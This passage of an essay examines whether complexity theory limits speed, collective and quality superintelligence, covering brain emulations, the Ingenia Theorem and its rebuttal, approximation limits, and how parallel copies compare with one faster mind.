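3. A faster machine, or more copies of it, can do more of this work in the same time without solving larger problems.
4. A hardness theorem says that a problem needs more than a certain number of steps. It cannot show that people lack the time to do what they do every day.

If all four are true, no hardness theorem rules out a speed superintelligence, or a collective one made of copies.

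Cognitive scientists use the first premise to judge their theories, and call it the Tractable Cognition thesis. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains that people can only have abilities that their limited mental resources can support in a realistic time. A theory of how we think is implausible if it requires the brain to take millions of years or use more particles than the universe contains. If a model of some ability turns out to require solving an intractable problem, researchers take this as a reason to revise the model rather than to conclude that people lack the ability.

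So when a person handles a task that looks NP-hard, they are doing something easier. Drivers choose routes that are good enough, and project managers make schedules that more or less work. A machine needs only to do the same easier task to match them. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Aaronson's remark that if P ≠ NP, the limitation plausibly applies to human brains as much as to electronic computers. Since brains do all that they do despite this limitation, it cannot be what prevents a computer from doing the same.

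The third premise needs more care, because a mind that thinks a million times faster still has to wait for experiments and deliveries, and a million copies that get in each other's way may achieve less than a thousand that don't. Bostrom's definition of collective superintelligence also requires it to far outperform any present organisation, and doing more of the same work will achieve that only if the results can be combined. These limits are serious, but they come from physics, logistics and management, not from NP-hardness.

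The conclusion covers only what people could have done with enough time. If a cure for some disease is two thousand years of ordinary research away, a million-fold increase in research should help greatly, provided the research can be sped up or divided, but it should not help if the cure is 2¹⁰⁰ years away. A critic can't conclude that more speed and more copies will change little just because a problem is exponentially hard. The critic would also have to show that people are already at the limit on the important problems, and that they want to solve a larger instance of those problems rather than another instance.

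### Workers who are no smarter

Whole brain emulation, an example from *Complexity no Bar to AI*, is the cleanest test of this argument because it involves no gain in quality. An emulation goes through the same thought processes as the person whose brain was scanned, so it has no new ability to solve NP-hard problems. If that person could not find the best route through 60 cities, the emulation can't either, unless it works on the problem for longer. A critic who thinks complexity makes advanced AI unimportant should therefore predict that emulations would change very little.

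The essay argues that it would be surprising if nothing worth calling a Singularity followed from emulations "through sheer numbers". Their owners could copy them onto as much hardware as they could buy. The essay mentions effects on mortality, neuroscience and the whole economy, and describes a scenario in which human-level minds run on pocket smartphones and perhaps outnumber humans.

The economist Robin Hanson had already worked out such a world in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes an economy run by emulated workers, or "ems". Hanson's ems think much as the people they came from did, but employers can copy the most productive ones as often as they like and run them faster than any human. The book is a forecast based on standard economics. Many of its details may be wrong, but none depends on an em solving a problem too hard for a person.

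Copying matters partly because a copy needs no training of its own. According to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, producing one Go player of world-champion strength takes millions of children who try the game and more than fifteen years of practice. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and other board games, also needed training, but a second AlphaZero needs only a second computer. Genewein and colleagues list copying among the advantages of digital minds over biological ones. A copy receives the original's memories as well as its program, so it starts with everything the original has learned.

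Suppose the first emulated engineer costs a billion dollars a year to run. If the cost fell fourfold a year, the same budget would pay for a million such engineers after ten years. Each would be as bad at large travelling salesman problems as the first, but together they would outnumber the workforce of almost any company, and no one would have had to recruit or teach them. The cost might fall more slowly for an emulation, since programmers would have less freedom to simplify it than they have with other AI systems. With improvements in hardware alone, the budget would pay for 58 engineers after ten years and a million after 34. But the rate depends on engineering and investment, and the limits from complexity theory don't affect it.

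One weakness of the example is that nobody has emulated a human brain. The example shows what would follow if a machine could do human work, but not whether a machine can.

### Could a proof rule out human-level AI?

The argument could fail completely at its second premise. If nobody can build a machine that works at the human level, there is nothing to speed up or copy, and presumably nothing to make smarter, so all three forms of superintelligence would be out of reach.

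*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends this position. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general intelligence of a human being, is impossible because creating it would require modelling systems "of a kind that mathematics cannot adequately model". The standard reply is that brains are physical systems and computers can simulate physical systems, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. The paper argues that this reply "establishes nothing".

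The essay has a point about the reply, because something can be computable in principle and still take longer than the age of the universe to compute. A computable brain therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can build a computer to match it. But the essay also seems to assume that engineers need a mathematical model of the mind before they can reproduce what it does. They have not needed one so far. Nobody had to model a programmer's or a mathematician's brain to build the AI systems that Genewein and colleagues mention. One helped to translate a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and another constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow.

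Such examples don't show that machines can do everything people do, but the argument from feasibility doesn't depend on that, because it can be applied to one task at a time. Wherever a machine already does a job as well as a person, running it faster or making more copies will get more of that job done, even if fully general AI never arrives.

*Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) presents a more precise challenge. Iris van Rooij is a cognitive scientist who has long defended the Tractable Cognition thesis. The paper assumes that thinking is a form of computation and allows that all human thinking may be tractable, which is nearly everything defenders of AI usually ask for. It still claims to prove that creating a human-like or human-level mind by learning from data is intractable.

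The proof is about an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave. Each item of data pairs a situation *s* with something that a person might do in it. Dr Ingenia may use any method of machine learning, present or future, to look for a program of at most *K* bits that behaves as people do. For every situation there is a set of possible behaviours, *B*, and a smaller set of human-like ones, *B*ₛ. A program that chose at random would be right with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*|, where the bars stand for the number of behaviours in the set. Dr Ingenia's program must satisfy

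Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*),

where *A*(*s*) is the program's choice, *n* is the length of the description of the situation, and ε(*n*) is a margin that may shrink as *n* grows, but no faster than some polynomial such as 1/*n* or 1/*n*². This is a very low bar. If ten replies out of a thousand would be human-like, chance is 1 per cent. With a margin of 1/*n* and situations described in 1,000 bits, 1.1 per cent is enough. Dr Ingenia's method doesn't even have to succeed every time, as long as its probability of success isn't negligible.

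Van Rooij and colleagues call their result the Ingenia Theorem. It relies on Shuichi Hirahara's 2022 proof that a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard. In this problem, we receive samples that each pair a string of bits *x* with a single bit *y*. We are promised that either some short, efficient program always predicts *y* from *x*, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to decide which is true, and it is NP-hard even though the two cases are very different.

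Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. We could give it the samples from the puzzle, treating each *x* as a situation and each *y* as a behaviour, run it several times, and test the resulting programs on fresh samples. If one of them beat chance, we would know that a perfect program exists. If none did, we would conclude that it doesn't. We would then have a fast way to solve an NP-hard problem with a small chance of error, and most researchers believe that no such way exists. Van Rooij and colleagues infer that there is no fast learning method, that the systems AI companies produce are "decoys", and that a real human-level AI is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades.

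Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the step of the proof that gives samples from the puzzle to the learning method. Dr Ingenia wanted a method that learns from human behaviour, but the puzzle's samples can come from any source that a computer can sample efficiently, so they may look nothing like human behaviour. A method that learns well from human behaviour may therefore fail on the puzzle, and if it does, the contradiction that the proof needs doesn't arise.

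To show that the proof must be flawed, Guerzhoy replaces the human behaviour in it with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. No step of the proof changes, because it assumes nothing about human behaviour except that it can be sampled efficiently. The proof would therefore show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, but a neural network did this successfully in 2012. It would also show that no machine can learn to tell whether an image is, on average, brighter or darker than medium grey, which only requires calculating the average brightness and comparing it with medium grey.

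Guerzhoy accepts that the proof can work if the theorem is about all efficiently sampled data. But then it shows only that some simple functions are impossible to learn quickly from examples, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant already pointed out in 1984. A standard example is data scrambled by a cryptographic code. To reach the conclusion about AI, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the unlearnable cases. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling a particular logic puzzle hard because it belongs to an NP-hard family, when the puzzle may have a special structure that makes it easy.

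This also affects the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers must have a harder time than Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage, with perfect data and a very low bar. Those advantages are real, but Dr Ingenia also needs a method that copes with every kind of data, including data no human would ever produce, and no real engineer needs that.

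Could someone repair the proof? Guerzhoy does not claim that it is impossible, but he sees three obstacles:

- A repaired proof needs a mathematical definition of human behaviour, and nobody has one. Human behaviour is certainly not arbitrary. People who play chess follow the rules of chess, and people who write mostly produce grammatical sentences.
- One might look for a part of human behaviour that is unlearnable, for instance when people carry out complicated algorithms with pen and paper. If the data include the working, learning may become easy. If they leave it out, the task may be hard for a dull reason, as it is hard to predict someone's coded messages without the key.
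- Every learning method has built-in tendencies to prefer some patterns over others. Networks designed for images learn about images more easily than a blind search would, and a method might suit human behaviour in the same way.

Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands. It again uses the distinction between worst cases and typical cases, this time for sources of data instead of maps. He acknowledges that he has not shown that human behaviour is easy to learn. But the argument from feasibility needs only that human-level AI is possible, so the burden is on anyone who offers a proof of the opposite.

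Experience also counts against the theorem's intended reading, because current AI systems beat chance by an enormous margin in everyday situations. If someone asks a chatbot for the capital of France, only a minute share of all possible strings of text would be a suitable answer, and the chatbot usually gives one. This conflicts with van Rooij and colleagues' claim that existing systems fail to meet even the low standard in the theorem. No finite set of tests can refute the theorem itself, since it is about what happens as situations become ever more complex. But that weakens it as a forecast, because the situations that people deal with at work are of limited complexity too.

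Van Rooij and Guest also warn, Radboud University reports, that some people now mistake AI models for explanations of the mind. This may be the more important concern for their own field. The mistake is like taking a tide table for an explanation of the tides, which people could predict from tables long before they could explain them. The warning is sensible advice for psychologists, but it gives less comfort to anyone worried about powerful AI, because a harbour master can bring a ship in safely with the table alone. A machine that does an engineer's work will have much the same effect on the world whether or not it helps explain how engineers think.

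Even a repaired theorem would not refute the whole argument. It would apply only to finding a mind from samples of behaviour, and someone who scanned a brain would have much more information to work with. It would also apply only to finding the first such program. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that the program, if Dr Ingenia ever found it, might run quickly, and by assumption it is at most *K* bits long. Copying *K* bits takes about *K* steps, so a second human-level mind would require little beyond a computer to run it on.

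## How far above humans can a smarter mind be if hard problems stay hard?

A faster mind, or a million copies of it, still uses the methods it had before. A quality superintelligence would have better methods, so it should help most on problems where extra speed or more copies make little difference. But hardness theorems apply to its methods too, and some critics conclude that even a much smarter mind could do only a little more than we can.

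### The case for a low ceiling

*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016) makes this argument carefully. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher, expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but he doubted that runaway growth in intelligence would follow, partly because even exponential growth in computing power is not enough to solve some problems. He considered the usual reply that AI programs rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that often work well on problems that are intractable in the worst case. But he thought that heuristics have limits too, and that a superhuman intelligence would still be unable to solve some classes of problems well, "even approximately".

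One of OpenAI's results from October 2026 illustrates the worry that a smarter mind may gain little on hard problems. The subset sum problem is to decide whether some of *n* given numbers add up to a target. Since 1974 the best guaranteed running time had been about 2^(0.5*n*). *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a method, found by an AI, that takes about 2^(0.49*n*). If we ignore constant factors, a computer that could handle 100 numbers with the old method can handle 102 in the same time with the new one.

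A more practical example from materials science is the band gap, a range of energies that a material's electrons cannot have. It affects the colour of an LED and how a transistor works, so engineers would like to predict it without making the material first. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons. But if we divide space into ten points in each direction, writing down the state of *N* electrons takes about 10^(3*N*) numbers. For a tiny piece of salt with 28 electrons, that is 10⁸⁴, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Each extra electron multiplies the total by a thousand, so a million times more memory would make room for only two more electrons.

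Physicists therefore use approximations. One common method takes about *N*³ steps, but its answer can be half the true band gap or less. A more accurate one takes about *N*⁴ steps. If the first takes a minute for 100 electrons and the second takes 100 minutes, then for 10,000 electrons the first takes about two years and the second about 19,000 years. Even the more accurate method was about 8 per cent off for diamond, a very simple crystal, when the physicist Mark van Schilfgaarde and colleagues tested a version of it in 2006.

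The same argument applies to planning. Running an economy perfectly would require assigning millions of tasks to workers and machines, and the general version of that scheduling problem is NP-hard. A machine might do this better than every human expert, but by too little to dominate anyone. Errors also accumulate when a plan depends on many predictions. If ten independent predictions are each 90 per cent reliable, all ten come true only about 35 per cent of the time.

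In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen sets out the assumptions that such arguments need. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are NP-hard or harder.
2. No agent can solve such a task unless it is small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger tasks than the others.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly greater rewards.
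5. Slightly greater rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. If each AI makes little difference, all AIs together make little difference.

If the premises were true, AI couldn't change the world much. Branwen accepts the reasoning but considers each of the first five premises questionable or false. The sixth is at least as doubtful, because a million emulated engineers would transform an industry even if one might make little difference.

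### Ways around a hardness theorem

The first premise is easy to believe because theorists have found NP-hard problems almost everywhere. In a post about a new textbook on computational hardness, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) mention that it is NP-complete to decide whether the next player in the board game Settlers of Catan can win this turn, and to decide whether a player of Super Mario Brothers can reach a given level. Children can still play both games because the theorems are about boards and levels of unlimited size and complexity, while the games sold in shops are small and designed so that people can finish them.

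Branwen also lists several ways around the theorem for larger problems. The simplest is that the theorem may depend on a false assumption, as the results based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) did. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler refutation a month after the first two, so the hypothesis looks even less likely to be revived.

A method may also work well on typical inputs even when the problem is hard in the worst case, as planning is. In 2012 the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen described a program that translates planning tasks into conditions on true-or-false variables, much like 3-SAT. For one airport task, the program found a plan by satisfying 142 million conditions on 1.46 million variables. The second premise is therefore wrong if "small" means small by human standards.

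Random choices sometimes help. Suppose the organisers of a conference want to count the ways to pair everyone off as roommates without putting enemies together. Counting them exactly is at least as hard as any problem in NP, but Aaronson picks out from OpenAI's October release a polynomial-time method that uses random choices to estimate the number. The method has a small chance of being wrong, which the organisers can make as small as they like by repeating it.

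The proven limits on approximation can be weaker when the inputs have a special structure. One example is the problem of choosing the fewest junctions in a road network so that every road has at least one of them at an end. In general, guaranteeing a solution within any fixed factor below two of the minimum is NP-hard. If at most three roads meet at any junction, Fortnow and Gasarch give a limit of 145/144, so hardness is proven only for guarantees closer than about 0.7 per cent to the minimum.

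There is still more room for improvement when an approximation is good enough. One map for the travelling salesman problem has 1,904,711 cities all over the world. By 2007, researchers had found a tour at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the best one. They could prove this without knowing the best tour because a simplified version of the problem gives a lower limit on the length of any tour. The proven limit of 0.8 per cent applies to the worst maps, which don't include this one.

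Finally, we can change the problem to make it easier. A warehouse robot may see less well than a person, but it can find its way by following bar codes on the floor. The subset method would take 130,000 years to plan the best route to 60 places, but if a delivery company asks its customers to collect their parcels from ten lockers, the same method takes a tenth of a millisecond.

Experts' attitudes have changed as these techniques improved. *AI and Intro Theory* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2025) recalls a cartoon from a classic 1979 textbook in which an employee tells his boss that he can't find a fast method for some problem, but neither could a long line of famous people. The moral was that one should give up on a problem after proving it NP-complete, whereas today such a proof is a reason to try other approaches. In November 2026 Fortnow went further on the Computational Complexity blog, asking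 what anyone could do with P = NP, apart from breaking codes, that they can't already do by other means.

### Where the ways around it close

Walsh was right that some problems resist approximation too, so Fortnow's question, though a good one, doesn't show that every hard problem has a way around it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes the unique games conjecture, now a theorem, as roughly the claim that one such problem can be extremely hard even to approximate poorly.

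When we divide rivals into two teams, the best division is the same whether we count the pairs we separate or the pairs we leave together, but only the first count has a good guarantee. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs of rivals and the best division leaves only ten together. A method that guarantees 87.8 per cent of the best possible number of separated pairs must separate about 870, so it may leave 130 together, thirteen times as many as necessary. According to *OpenAI Math Collection*, it is NP-hard to guarantee that the number left together is within any fixed multiple of the minimum, however large the multiple. If each pair left together is likely to start a fight, we need a guarantee on the second count.

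This limit still only rules out guarantees for all inputs, so a clever heuristic may do well on the rivals we actually have. Cryptographers try to design codes that defeat heuristics too, and a nearly correct key is useless. But an attacker can sometimes avoid the hard mathematics altogether. Branwen describes how the US National Security Agency has intercepted computers in the post and planted bugs in them.

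The band gap is harder to judge. *OpenAI Math Collection* lists a proof that an energy problem for electrically charged particles is QMA-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP. So even quantum computers probably can't solve every case quickly. But engineers care about materials they can make, and a real crystal usually settles into its state in a practical amount of time, which suggests it is not one of the hardest cases. No theorem establishes how accurate a fast approximation for diamond can be.

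Nobody has shown that much better approximations exist, so a believer in superintelligence should not assume that a smarter physicist would find them. But we can't conclude from the present errors that such approximations are impossible either, because those errors come from the methods that humans had found by 2006.

Some questions are out of reach because information is missing, not because the computation is too long. If my password is the name of my first cat, and nothing you have read gives any clue to that name, you won't work it out by thinking harder. A physicist also can't work out from equations alone which impurities are in a particular block of silicon. A superintelligence would have to gather the missing information, just as we do. This limit may matter more than NP-hardness, because it applies to easy problems as well as hard ones, and because measurements and experiments take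 time.

### How far away is the ceiling?

The third premise holds in some cases, including, so far, subset sum. But the theorems don't limit how much better one heuristic solver can be than another. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Scott Aaronson on this point. To defeat humanity, he writes, robots would need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics that we picked up" from evolution, not a way to solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

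Aaronson's point removes a supposed barrier, but it leaves open how much better a machine's heuristics could be than ours. If ours are already excellent, a machine with better ones could still gain very little.

Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies to Walsh that the limits on intelligence may be so far away that no machine will reach them in practice, and that a machine doesn't have to solve undecidable problems to be superintelligent. Both points seem right. His suggestion that quantum computers would avoid most of the limits from complexity theory is less convincing, since nobody knows how a quantum computer could solve NP-hard problems quickly.

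Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, had earlier sounded more like Walsh. In a passage he quotes in the reply, he wrote that if P ≠ NP, some problems will always remain only approximately solvable, and that any better solutions will come from more hardware, "not higher intelligence". The claim about hardware doesn't follow. Christofides and Serdyukov used a new idea, rather than better hardware, to lower the guarantee for the travelling salesman problem to 1.5 times the best length. If P ≠ NP, such ideas can only improve solutions up to a limit, but people may not have reached that limit.

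Walsh and Yampolskiy disagree about whether shrinking gains imply a ceiling. Walsh gives the example of a machine that improves itself repeatedly, each time by half as much as the time before. If the first improvement adds half of its original intelligence, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which never exceeds 2. Yampolskiy answers with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose terms also shrink towards zero but whose total eventually passes any number. His mathematics is right, but the sum grows so slowly that it needs 12,367 terms to pass 10 and about 272 million to pass 20. A machine that improved this way would seem to have reached a ceiling even though none existed.

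Could intelligence itself have a maximum? Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, starts from a definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In mathematical form, the intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ),

where the sum is over all computable environments μ. *V*(π, μ) is how well the agent can expect to do in environment μ, and *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simple environments therefore count for more. One that takes ten more bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight.

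On this measure, every agent scores between 0 and 1, and a theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score. Intelligence therefore has an upper bound, but no computer can run AIXI, and we can't tell from the bound how close a machine with limited computing power can get.

Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, uses games to explain what an upper bound on intelligence would mean. If the whole world were a game of noughts and crosses, a competent child would already be as intelligent as possible, because nobody can improve on a strategy that never loses. A machine could play a billion times faster but no better. Chess also has a perfect strategy, but finding it by searching every line of play to the end would take far too long for any computer we could build. So chess players can keep improving without ever reaching the bound.

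It is also unclear how to measure the distance. Suppose a perfect chess player has intelligence 1, and a program improves from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999. On this scale, progress has almost stopped. But if we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − *I*), where *I* is the original score, the same program goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000. Hutter finds the original scale more natural. The choice of scale doesn't change what the program can do, so neither scale measures how much the improvement matters.

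Hutter knows of no good argument that humans are close to the top of the scale of intelligence, and doubts that we are, but he can't rule it out. Walsh sees no reason to think that human intelligence is near the limit, and little reason to think that the limit must be far beyond us. Complexity theory doesn't settle the matter, because its theorems compare methods with problems and don't measure where humans are on the scale.

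### How much is a small improvement worth?

Even if humans were close to the ceiling, closing the remaining gap might be very valuable. The size of the gap doesn't determine the value of closing it, though critics and defenders of the complexity argument often treat the two as the same. A computer can calculate trillions more digits of π than any person, but this benefits hardly anyone. Raising the reliability of each of ten independent predictions from 90 to 99 per cent is an improvement of only nine percentage points, but it raises the chance that all ten come true from 35 to 90 per cent.

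Branwen's example is chess. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history, reached a peak rating of about 2882. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of 3358. The standard formula for the expected score of player A against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A)/400)),

where *R*_A and *R*_B are their ratings. The difference here is 476, so Komodo's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−1.19)), or about 0.94. Since a draw counts as half a point, this could mean 94 wins and six losses in 100 games, or 88 wins and 12 draws. Taking it as a 94 per cent chance of winning each game, Branwen calculates that Komodo would win about 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. The exact figure deserves little trust, because programs mostly earn their ratings against other programs, but nobody doubts who would win.

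The example shows that it was possible to perform far better than the best human at a task people had studied for centuries. Computers beat the game's champions even though the game is hard, and they also beat the best Go players. On boards of unlimited size, deciding who will win a game of Go is at least as hard as any problem in NP, and probably harder.

But chess is unusual in ways that favour the machine. It has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and a program can practise against itself millions of times and learn at once whether it won. A doctor or a diplomat has none of these advantages. Chess also turns a small difference in skill into a complete victory, because only one player can win. Many valuable activities don't magnify small differences in this way. If a new drug cures 1 per cent more patients than the old one, that is the whole benefit, however badly the rival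 company does. Chess players also start with equal armies. If Carlsen began with several extra pieces, Komodo would lose despite its better judgement.

The fourth premise is sometimes true and sometimes badly wrong, depending on whether rewards go to whoever is best or to everyone in proportion to the quality of their work. A delivery company can be in both situations at once. Suppose it has revenue of £1 billion a year, spends £500 million on driving, and makes a profit of £30 million. If a better planner makes its routes 2 per cent shorter and cheaper, it saves £10 million and its profit rises by a third. Once its competitors have bought the same planner, much of the gain will probably go to customers through prices about 1 per cent lower. The improvement may decide which companies survive, but it is modest for society as a whole.

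The fifth premise leaves out compound growth. A fund that grows by 6 per cent a year is 61 per cent larger after 50 years than one that grows by 5 per cent. The gap keeps widening only if the advantage lasts, and rivals often copy a good trading strategy. A lead in general intelligence might be harder to copy, but that is a guess about people and companies, not a result in complexity theory.

Comparing humans with other animals gives another reason to doubt that shrinking gains must have small consequences. Branwen notes that a human has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat, and argues that each extra neuron probably added less than the one before. Humans still came to dominate the planet and travel to the moon.

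Mathematics may be better evidence than chess, because nobody can list all the possible moves in advance. Nathan Myhrvold, formerly Microsoft's chief technology officer, argued from complexity theory that people who can push forward the boundary of hard problems need not worry about a lack of work, at least for now. Branwen replied that chess and Go are hard in the same sense and that machines had already mastered them. Myhrvold's example looks poorly chosen since OpenAI released 372 solved problems in October 2026. The AI systems may have succeeded mainly by working faster and in greater numbers than mathematicians can, in which case the results are weaker evidence about quality. But human mathematicians were not near a ceiling, and complexity theory had given no reason to expect that they were.

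### Which claims about smarter minds are ruled out?

The table applies the theorems to some particular claims. As before, "fast" means polynomial time.

| Claim about a smarter mind | What the theorems show |
|---|---|
| It can decide, for every program, whether the program will stop | Impossible |
| It has a fast method that finds the best route on every map | Impossible if P ≠ NP |
| It has a fast method that always separates at least 88 per cent of the best possible number of rival pairs | Impossible if P ≠ NP |
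| It can find nearly the best routes for a real delivery company | Possible, and existing programs do it |
| It can predict the band gap of every material engineers want to make to within 1 per cent | Not settled |
| It has better ideas than human scientists about which experiment to try next | Not ruled out |

If P ≠ NP, we shouldn't expect any mind to find exact solutions to very large problems of the hardest kind. A superintelligence therefore almost certainly couldn't optimise everything perfectly. But most of the worrying claims about superintelligence require only that it usually make better choices than people do on problems that both solve imperfectly.

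To show that a smarter mind would gain little, a critic has to estimate, for each important kind of work, how close humans are to the best achievable performance and how much the remaining improvement would be worth. A smarter mind could shorten the best known tour of 1,904,711 cities by at most 0.0474 per cent, but nobody has a comparable figure for designing a drug, running a company or improving an AI system.

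## Which work can be shared among copies, and which needs one faster mind?

If each step of a task needs the result of the one before, only one copy of a mind can work on it at a time, so a million copies are no substitute for one mind running a million times faster. Theorists worked out the consequences of this limit for computers with many processors, and the same reasoning applies to copies of a mind.

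### Work and depth

The work *W* of a computation is its total number of steps. Its depth *D* is the length of the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. A single processor needs *W* units of time, and no number of processors can finish in less than *D*.

In 1974 the computer scientist Richard Brent gave a simple bound for the cases in between. With *p* processors, the time is at most

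*W*/*p* + *D*.

This holds because the steps can be sorted into *D* rounds, with each step depending only on results from earlier rounds. If a round contains *w* steps, *p* processors finish it in *w*/*p* units of time, rounded up to a whole number. Rounding adds at most one unit per round, so the total time is at most *W*/*p* + *D*. No schedule can take less than *W*/*p* or less than *D*, so this bound is at most twice the best possible time.

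The table applies this to three imaginary projects. Each would take one person a million hours, or 114 years without sleep.

| Project | Depth | A million copies, at most | One mind a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million unrelated reports | 1 hour | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| A large design that needs 1,000 hours of successive drafts | 1,000 hours | 6 weeks | 1 hour |
| One argument in which every hour builds on the last | 1,000,000 hours | 114 years | 1 hour |

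Speed is therefore more useful for thinking than the number of copies. A fast enough mind can do the work of a million copies by taking their jobs in turn, but the copies can't match its speed on a single job in which each step depends on the one before. The bound also overstates how much the copies can do, because it assumes that they exchange results instantly and never get in each other's way.

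In 1999 the cryptographer Ron Rivest published a puzzle designed so that its steps had to be done in order. The solver starts with the number 2, squares it, keeps the remainder after dividing by a certain 616-digit number, and repeats this with each new remainder about 80 trillion times. Rivest expected it to take 35 years, but Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in 2019 after three and a half years on an ordinary computer. A million such computers would hardly have helped, since each squaring uses the previous remainder, but one computer a million times faster would have finished in under two minutes.

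But the puzzle has a shortcut. The 616-digit number is the product of two primes, and anyone who knows them can skip almost all the squarings, which is how Rivest could prepare the puzzle without solving it. So depth, like running time, is a property of the method used. Showing that copies can't help with a problem would require showing that every reasonable method for solving it is deep.

### Are some problems sequential by nature?

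The class NC contains the problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly, meaning that a polynomial number of processors can solve them in time bounded by a fixed power of log *n*, where *n* is the size of the input. Finding the largest number in a list is in NC. The processors can compare the numbers in pairs, keep the larger of each pair, and repeat until one number is left. For a million numbers this takes only 20 rounds, because log₂ 1,000,000 is about 20.

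A problem can need a great deal of work and still be easy to share. Matrix multiplication is in NC, so the lower bound that OpenAI proved in November sets a minimum on the total work, but a million processors can still divide it. Trying every route for a delivery van takes an enormous amount of work, but the depth is small because each processor can check its own list of routes. NP-hardness and depth are different obstacles, so showing that a problem has one doesn't show that it has the other.

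The problems in P that seem hardest to share are called P-complete. Any other problem in P can be turned into a P-complete one by a translation that is itself easy to share, so an NC method for one P-complete problem would give an NC method for every problem in P. The standard example is working out the output of a circuit, given its inputs and a list of its gates. Each gate is quick to evaluate, but it may need the output of an earlier gate, which may need the output of one before that.

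Most researchers believe that some problems in P have no fast parallel method. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) depends on this assumption, which it calls "widely-held but unproven". The assumption has better support than the conjectures about 3SUM and shortest routes that failed in autumn 2026, because theorists have found P-complete problems in many different fields and nobody has found a fast parallel method for any of them. Such a method for one would give a method for all. The evidence for P ≠ NP is of the same kind, and it has the same weakness of resting on failed searches.

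Liu and colleagues use cellular automata to illustrate that even a very simple process may have to be computed step by step. In these automata, each cell in a row is on or off, and a fixed rule with only eight cases determines the next row from each cell and its two neighbours. Suppose we want to know whether a certain cell will be on after 1,024 rows. Under Rule 90, a cell comes on if exactly one of its neighbours was on, and we can skip straight to the answer by applying the rule once to the two cells 1,024 places to the left and right in the starting row. Under Rule 110, which is no more complicated to write down, the problem is P-complete. If P-complete problems are inherently sequential, as is commonly believed, there is no general way to skip ahead.

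Predicting a physical system can also be sequential. Idealised billiard balls bouncing off each other and off walls can carry out any computation, so predicting their exact positions is at least as sequential as running a computer program. A simulation can divide space among a million processors, but it still has to compute the time steps in order.

Liu and colleagues point out that these results, like NP-hardness results, apply only to worst cases and exact answers. An astronomer predicting where the planets will be next year doesn't need a simulation that could also run a computer program.

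### Why language models write out their reasoning

Most language models are transformers, neural networks that pass a text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer processes all the words at the same time, which suits chips with thousands of small processors. But a model with 96 layers does only 96 rounds of computation in one pass, whether the question has ten words or ten thousand.

Imagine five cups in a row. Someone rearranges them *n* times, and we want to know where each cup ends up. Helpers can share this task by combining the rearrangements in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. A thousand rearrangements take ten rounds, and a million take twenty. The task is very easy to share, but the number of rounds still grows with *n*, so a network with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few for this method. A network could skip the rounds by memorising the result of every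 possible sequence, but five cups can be rearranged in 120 ways, so there are 120ⁿ sequences. Theorists have proved that transformers of fixed depth and limited precision can't solve this problem for every *n* in one pass, unless another widely trusted conjecture is false.

A model can get around this by writing down the order of the cups after each rearrangement, then reading that note on its next pass and continuing from there. Liu and colleagues calculate that if a model with 96 layers writes 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), it goes through about 3.1 million layers one after another (96 × 32,768).

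Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from writing out intermediate steps. If the number of steps grows only as log *n*, where *n* is the length of the input, it gains very little. If the number grows in proportion to *n*, the transformer can do any task that requires keeping track of a fixed number of possible states, such as the order of five cups. If the number can grow as any polynomial in *n*, a slightly modified transformer can solve exactly the problems in P. These include the P-complete problems, so in theory written reasoning removes the limit completely by taking more time.

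A model writes each token after reading the ones before it, so a second copy can't write the second half of an argument while the first copy is still writing the first half. Copies can try different arguments or check separate parts of a finished one. Only faster hardware or a better method can speed up a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before.

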